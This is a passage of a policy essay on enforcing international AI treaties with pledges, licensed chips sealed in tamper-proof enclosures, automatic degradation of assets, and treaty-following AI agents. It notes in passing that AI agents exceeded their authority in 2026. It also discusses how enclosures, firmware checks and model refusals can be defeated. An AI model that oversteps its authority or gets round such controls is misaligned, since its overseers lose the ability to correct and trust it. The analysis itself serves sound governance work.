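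Even if the owner has no other copy, it still has its data, software and engineers, so it can train the model again or train a new one on saved answers from the old one. If it has enough chips at home, it loses some money and a few months.

The holder would therefore have to limit or monitor the owner's other chips too, which would also make a hidden copy less useful. A single server with eight recent AI chips can hold a terabyte of weights, but running the model for a whole army or economy takes large data centres, which are much easier to find than a memory card. If the parties can control those data centres, the chips are the better pledge, and taking custody of the weights adds little.

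### A copy for inspectors

States might also deposit weights so that others could test them. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies must measure, before releasing a new model widely, how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use, which they could do by checking the file's fingerprint. The owner could still keep as many copies as it liked.

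Like the warheads in Turner's strategic escrow, an inspection copy is not a pledge, because the owner would lose nothing by breaking its promise. If an inspector stole the file, the copy could accidentally become a disclosure deposit. Testing it in a neutral data centre of the kind Harack and colleagues propose would reduce that risk.

The tests could still make a separate pledge more effective. Suppose a state has deposited gold worth 100 to it as security for a promise not to release dangerous models. If the judge has only rumours as evidence, the state might have a 50 per cent chance of losing the gold after a breach and a 20 per cent chance of losing it even if it kept the promise. The gold would then deter breaches worth up to 30 to the state. If the tests changed those chances to 80 and 5 per cent, the same gold would deter breaches worth up to 75.

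## An AI system as holder and judge of the pledge

A neutral country might be too frightened to destroy a superpower's chips, and governments that share the key to a secret might all hold back for the same reason. Some researchers therefore want to rely less on people to enforce pledges, and have proposed AI chips that stop running when a licence expires, sensors that lock a state's weapons after it attacks, and AI systems that refuse orders to breach a treaty.

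### Custody, judgment and forfeiture

Enforcing a pledge involves keeping it safe, deciding whether the giver has broken its promise, and carrying out the forfeiture. Different parties can do these jobs, as when the Bank of England held Iran's money and Algeria was the judge. Ethereum's network does all three itself, which is possible because its ledger contains both the deposits and the proof of any offence.

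Machines are best at carrying out forfeiture, provided that the pledge is electronic. Software can cut off a data centre's power in an instant, but somebody has to carry gold out of a vault. Custody is limited in much the same way, since a machine can guard a chip sealed inside it or a file it has encrypted, but guarding a province takes an army.

How well an AI system could judge whether a state has kept a promise depends on the promise. A processor can count the calculations that go into training an AI model. But if the power fails across Shanghai, investigators may need months to learn whether the United States caused it, and an AI system would have to rely on the same doubtful evidence.

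### A processor that guards the chip

The most detailed design for a machine enforcer comes from three linked reports that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned in 2025. In the overview, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, start from the difficulty of finding any institution that all the major powers would trust to inspect their AI projects. They propose building the inspector into the chips. It would work like this:

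1. A factory seals an AI chip and its memory into a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second chip called the guarantee processor.
2. Data and instructions reach the AI chip only through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt whatever comes out.
3. For each piece of work, the guarantee processor writes a signed receipt that records what data went in, how much calculation the chip did and what result it produced.
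4. Guarantee processors in different enclosures exchange receipts and add them up, because training a large model takes thousands of chips.
5. The processors compare the total with the agreed rules. They can report the answer to other states and, if the treaty provides for it, block any work that would break a rule.

Suppose a treaty limits the training of any model to 100 units of computation, and three chips have done 40, 35 and 20 units on the same model. The guarantee processors can certify that the total is below 100 without revealing that it is 95. If the next step needs another 10 units, they block it.

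The chips in this example prevent the breach rather than punish it, so they are not a pledge. They would become one if they also needed an operating licence, a signed digital message that lets them run for a limited time. Other states could refuse to renew the licence of a government that had broken a promise, even one unrelated to computing. The licence has to expire by itself because the owner controls what reaches the chips and would block any order to stop. The government giving the pledge would keep the chips at home and use them daily, but could lose the use of them if it broke its promise.

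Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest letting two rival blocs of states each disable much of the other's computing power by withholding licences. The computing power in each bloc's data centres would then serve as a hostage held by the other. Aarne and Petrie call this a less explosive version of the threats of sabotage described in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

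Guarantee processors can enforce a rule only if someone can state it in technical terms. An AI system searching a program for security flaws does the same calculations whether its owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could reliably detect even whether it was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. A licence avoids this difficulty by leaving such judgments to the governments that sign it, but those governments may judge dishonestly.

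### Who signs the rules

AI changes quickly, so the rules would need regular updates. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and a guarantee processor accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and chips without a newer set lock down. This stops an owner from ignoring an update it dislikes.

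It also gives every approver a way to blackmail the others, because all guarded chips eventually stop if any one approver refuses to sign anything. An approver that had secretly found a way round the restrictions on its own chips could refuse deliberately. This form of holder's opportunism would leave it with the only large data centres still running.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the old rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. The number of signatures required for an extension creates its own problems, as a case with three approvers shows.

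| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | How an approver could abuse this |
|---|---|
| Three | Any one of them can threaten to let every chip lock |
| Two | Two of them can make demands on the third |
| One | One can agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres |

The guarantee processors could expose a secret extension by reporting which rules they are running, but a government might claim that those chips had been lost in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not produce two conflicting ones. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

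Governments that dislike the idea of approvers could make what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments. Two rival states would each set a rule for their own chips that they could not cancel for a fixed period. If each commitment lasted a year and both states had promised to renew six months before it ran out, a missed renewal would give the other side six months' warning. This is much simpler than a world body of approvers. It would suit a promise that both states are willing to keep renewing, but it cannot stop a state from letting its commitment lapse.

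### Opening the enclosure

The owner keeps the chips in its own building, so it can attack their enclosures with drills, lasers and X-rays. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two kinds of defence. A tamper-evident enclosure uses seals and cameras so that inspectors will notice a break-in, but leaves the punishment to governments. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the chip before the attacker can reach it.

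The responsive kind might have a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and battery-powered sensors detect this even when the attacker has unplugged the machine. They then erase the secret keys and destroy the chip. A charged capacitor could destroy the chip by applying too much voltage. Chip designers could also build in thousands of tiny antifuses, which permanently connect parts of the circuit when triggered, or use nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the components. Designers could add capacitors to existing designs fairly easily, but antifuses have to be part of the chip from the beginning.

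The battery is inconvenient, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a way to do without it. The device calculates its secret key from measurements of its enclosure, so cutting the enclosure open changes the measurements and the key is lost. Petrie and Aarne point out that this calculation may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks. The key would also have to protect something the chip cannot run without, such as its basic software. One disloyal employee of the manufacturer could give an attacker a copy of that software that worked on every chip.

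Chips inside an enclosure have to be cooled and repaired. The most powerful ones in 2025 gave off up to 1,200 watts each, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without letting a probe in. If the enclosure destroys itself when it detects tampering, a technician's mistake can also set it off. A state that pledged a million chips would want to know how often such accidents happened.

In April 2025 only four products had the highest rating under the American government's standard for tamper-resistant devices, all small security modules made by IBM and Private Machines. Petrie and Aarne thought that a state could probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, though they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost matters most when an attacker wants to free many chips, since stealing a model may require opening only one enclosure. A team that could open a hundred enclosures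 a day would need 27 years to free a million chips, whereas a flaw in the software might free them all in an afternoon.

Petrie and Aarne estimated that redesigning the leading chips to include guarantee processors would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the whole process would therefore end between 2030 and 2034. Adding the equipment to existing machines might take two to four years if it fitted easily, after a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They had aimed for large-scale use by 2027. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still thought the technology might need several years.

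New firmware could bring licences to existing chips sooner, but an attacker can sometimes defeat it by disturbing the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the manufacturer's signature. Such licences might deter a smuggler but would be unlikely to stop a government with its own laboratories.

### Locking the attacker's own assets

Patell and Guest's "automatic degradation" goes further, because it is meant to punish an attack that may have nothing to do with training AI. Machinery would lock or gradually disable important American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, if credible evidence showed that the United States had carried out a first strike, which they define as an attack designed to prevent or limit retaliation. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres. They say a rival may already have a crude manual version,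 since hackers such as the Volt Typhoon group have broken into American infrastructure.

The assets never leave the United States, so no host country has to be willing to destroy them. The difficulty is instead making sure that the evidence of an attack is real. An enemy that wanted to cripple the United States could fake an American attack to trigger the automatic degradation of the assets. Patell and Guest compare this with another of their proposals, the active shield, a weapon that cannot fire until its sensors detect an attack. An enemy has to hide a real attack to keep a shield from firing, perhaps by jamming the signal, whereas it has to fake an attack to trigger degradation. Forging an authenticated message is usually harder than jamming it, but creating a false radar or seismic reading may be easier than suppressing every trace of a real event.

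Honest mistakes could do as much damage. Suppose that the chance of an American first strike in any year is one in a thousand, and that the sensors detect 95 per cent of real strikes and raise one false alarm a century. Over a thousand years, they would on average report about one real strike and ten false ones. Over a treaty lasting twenty years, the United States would have an 18 per cent chance of losing its assets through a false alarm. If the assets were worth 100, then under the participation condition the United States should refuse the treaty unless it was worth at least 18 to the country.

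People could have the power to stop the system, as the Security Council could have stopped the automatic return of sanctions on Iran. Patell and Guest are undecided about whether to allow this. Without an override, a false alarm could be disastrous, but with one, a country powerful enough to dominate the world might also be able to escape the punishment.

The answer depends on who can cancel the punishment. The United States could not have this power, because an aggressive president would use it. The supposed victim is a better choice, since it knows whether it has been attacked, and a government destroyed in an attack could not cancel the punishment. But a hostile government might let the punishment go ahead after a false alarm, and the survivors of a real attack might be forced at gunpoint to cancel it. A neutral panel could share the power with the victim, although each additional person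 who can cancel the punishment is another person the attacker can threaten.

A temporary lock would reduce the harm from mistakes. The assets could unlock after a week unless a panel confirmed the attack. If the assets were weapons, however, a week might be long enough for an enemy that had forged the evidence to invade. It would be safer to lock assets that a state needs for conquest or economic growth but not for defence, such as the data centres where it trains new AI systems. Narrow triggers would also help. Patell and Guest note that a missile designed to disable itself over a certain country has to detect only its own location, which is far easier than working out who started a war.

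### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) favour preventing a breach over punishing it. Their proposal covers governments' use of AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, for military, intelligence or economic work. A treaty-following agent obeys its government except when an order would violate a designated treaty. Before acting, it interprets the treaty and checks its orders against the text.

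There are modest precedents. AI companies already train their systems to follow written principles, and Scale AI marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on data that included the laws of war. Maas and Olasunkanmi think agents of this kind could give states a commitment that carries itself out, if researchers can overcome the technical, legal and political hurdles. Other governments might then not need to read every order a ministry gave its agents, which no ministry would allow. AI might otherwise make treaty loopholes a worse problem, because a machine can search for them without tiring, and these agents could help with that too.

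A treaty-following agent holds no pledge, so a government that gets round its refusal to help break a treaty forfeits nothing. Patell and Guest point out that users still get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. The government could also use a different model, or human officers. The refusal would be more of an obstacle in a country whose army had come to depend on AI for supplies and planning.

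Treaty-following agents would therefore be more useful against a reckless official than against a determined government. Running them on guarded chips would make them harder to replace. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule under which chips run a powerful model only with agreed safeguards in place. Treaty-following could be one of those safeguards, though it would then be only as secure as the chips' enclosures.

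| Question | Licensed chips | Automatic degradation | Treaty-following AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the giver put at risk? | The use of its own AI chips | AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure | Nothing |
| Who holds it? | The giver, with a guarantee processor in each enclosure | The giver, with locks it cannot remove | Nobody |
| Who decides that the giver broke its promise? | The states that sign the licences | Sensors and software | The agent, before it acts |
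| What happens then? | The chips stop when the licence expires | The assets lock or stop working | The agent refuses the order |
| When does the giver get it back? | When the signers renew the licence | After an agreed time, or never | There is nothing to return |

### Can a machine enforce a treaty without coercive power?

Once a state has put its chips into tamper-proof enclosures, a machine can shut them down without an army. Petrie and colleagues are right that chips set only to verify compliance would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. But somebody would still have to get the chips into the scheme, keep them there and deal with states that did not join.

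An AI system cannot take custody of a chip if the owner refuses to hand it over for sealing, just as the tribunal could not make Iran refill the Security Account. Once the chip is sealed, only the enclosure protects it from recapture, and the best enclosures of 2025 would probably not have kept out a determined state. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have inspectors visit the data centres even if the chips enforced the rules automatically.

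Assets outside the scheme are harder still to deal with. A state could make unguarded chips in a secret factory, stockpile old ones or train a new AI system with no locks. Aarne and Petrie would register chip factories, powerful chips and data centres, and they expect national intelligence agencies to hunt for the rest. They assume that states would retaliate against any cheating they discovered. Patell and Guest suggest that building unlocked AI systems could itself trigger the degradation of a country's existing assets, but somebody would have to discover the new systems first. Both schemes therefore need spies as well as an AI system, and Aarne and Petrie's also needs governments that are able to punish cheating.

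Rivals would also have to trust a machine they did not build. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of putting subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, so China would want to examine every part of an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides develop the enclosure together and justify each choice to each other. The two sides could also use two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and let the chip run only when both gave the same answer. That would defeat a back door in either processor, but it might also let one bloc stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree.

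Inspectors could take finished devices apart to check that the factory had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie would test one in a thousand at random. If somebody had doctored 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would be above 99 per cent. A single doctored chip would almost certainly get through. Sampling therefore protects well against secret large-scale training but hardly at all against the theft of a model.

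All these precautions assume a machine with a narrow task. A general-purpose AI agent would be a better judge of a confused crisis, because it could read reports and weigh conflicting evidence, but it would have more freedom to act in ways nobody intended. AI agents repeatedly exceeded their authority in 2026, so no state should let one guard a pledge unless people or simpler machines can stop it. It would be sensible for AI systems to gather and analyse evidence, governments to keep the power to judge, and simple hardware to lock the pledge.

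### Treaties that rely on inspection and force

Other proposals leave enforcement to governments. MIRI's draft treaty backs inspection with sanctions and ultimately force. Its great advantage is that it can reach a secret data centre full of unguarded chips. It could also begin sooner, since inspectors can use seals, cameras and visits while engineers are still designing enclosures. But governments would have to decide whether to attack, and a government that might bomb a data centre in a small country would be much more hesitant to bomb one in China or the United States.

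Aarne and Petrie analyse a milder agreement in which chips prove that each state is obeying the rules, and a state that finds another cheating abandons the rules too. They ask whether anyone would gain by cheating first. Let the agreement be worth 1 to a state, and let winning an unrestricted race to build advanced AI be worth W. The race ends in disaster for everyone with probability d. If it does not, the state that cheated first wins with probability f. Losing is worth nothing, so a state keeps to the agreement if

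W × (1 − d) × f < 1

The table shows how good a cheat's chance of winning has to be before cheating pays.

| Value of winning | If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent | If it is 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 56 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 3 | 37 per cent | 48 per cent |

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that states value victory at 1.5 times the agreement (W) and face a 10 per cent risk of disaster (d), and conclude that the agreement could hold if states discovered cheating quickly. The conclusion is fragile, because if governments value victory at three times the agreement, even a state with an equal chance of winning could expect to gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie also say that no lead would tempt a state to cheat if d were greater than 1/W, but by their own inequality the limit should be 1 − 1/W. If W is 3, the risk of disaster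 would have to be above two-thirds, not one-third.

Aarne and Petrie find that chips that enforce an agreement may make cheating more rewarding than chips that only verify compliance. If the chips only verify, the honest side can respond as soon as it detects a breach, so the cheat gets little head start. If they also enforce, a state that has secretly learned to disable the restrictions can pull ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. However, enforcement also stops states from leaving the agreement on impulse. Aarne and Petrie expect chips that only verify to be more stable unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive.

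A pledge can be added to this model. Suppose winning is worth 2, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and the first to cheat wins 75 per cent of the races that avoid disaster. Cheating is then worth 1.35, against 1 for keeping the agreement. A pledge worth 0.35 would remove the temptation if the cheater was certain to lose it. But if winning allowed the cheater to take the pledge back, the cheater would lose it only in the 32.5 per cent of cases when it did not win. The pledge would then have to be worth about 1.08, which is more than the agreement itself is worth.

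This favours pledges that a machine destroys or locks at once over pledges that a custodian keeps. It also shows why governments would probably need both licensed chips and inspectors backed by sanctions. The chips could penalise a breach without a war, and the inspectors would deal with whatever the chips could not detect. For the next few years governments would have to rely mostly on inspection, because the enclosures do not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust.

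### Appointing, correcting and dismissing the enforcer

The states that agreed on the design would in effect appoint a machine enforcer. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, the factory puts the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor, and the chips use those keys to check the approvers' signatures. The choice of approvers would therefore last, and a country that became powerful twenty years later would have no say unless the existing approvers gave it one. Smaller countries might share a key and vote as a bloc, which would give them some reason to join.

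Correcting the enforcer could be harder than appointing it. If an engineer found a serious flaw in the rules, every approver would have to sign the repair, and one that was profiting from the flaw could refuse. Treaty-following AI raises a further problem. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as essential for preventing accidents, but rivals cannot depend on a government's agents if that government can change their goals by itself. Letting nobody change them would make any mistake in the treaty or the training permanent. A reasonable compromise would be to require both the owner and its rival to sign any change, while letting either of them switch the agent off.

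Disputes about a particular judgment could go to the special arbitral or judicial bodies that Maas and Olasunkanmi consider, which would tell the agents how to interpret a treaty. Such a body could overrule a refusal based on a bad interpretation, but it could do little about automatic degradation, which would be over before the judges met.

The parties could remove the enforcer by letting its rules expire, so they would have to agree beforehand what the chips would do after that. If all the chips became unrestricted, a state planning a breach could wait for the expiry date. If they all stopped working, the country that depended least on AI could ruin the others by refusing to renew. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback that still allows small-scale computing and perhaps the use of models already known to be safe, though they think this would be too difficult to build into early versions.

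A state that wanted to leave while the rules were in force would have to make new chips without guarantee processors. In 2025 no country could produce the most advanced chips alone, so the other states would probably have time to react.
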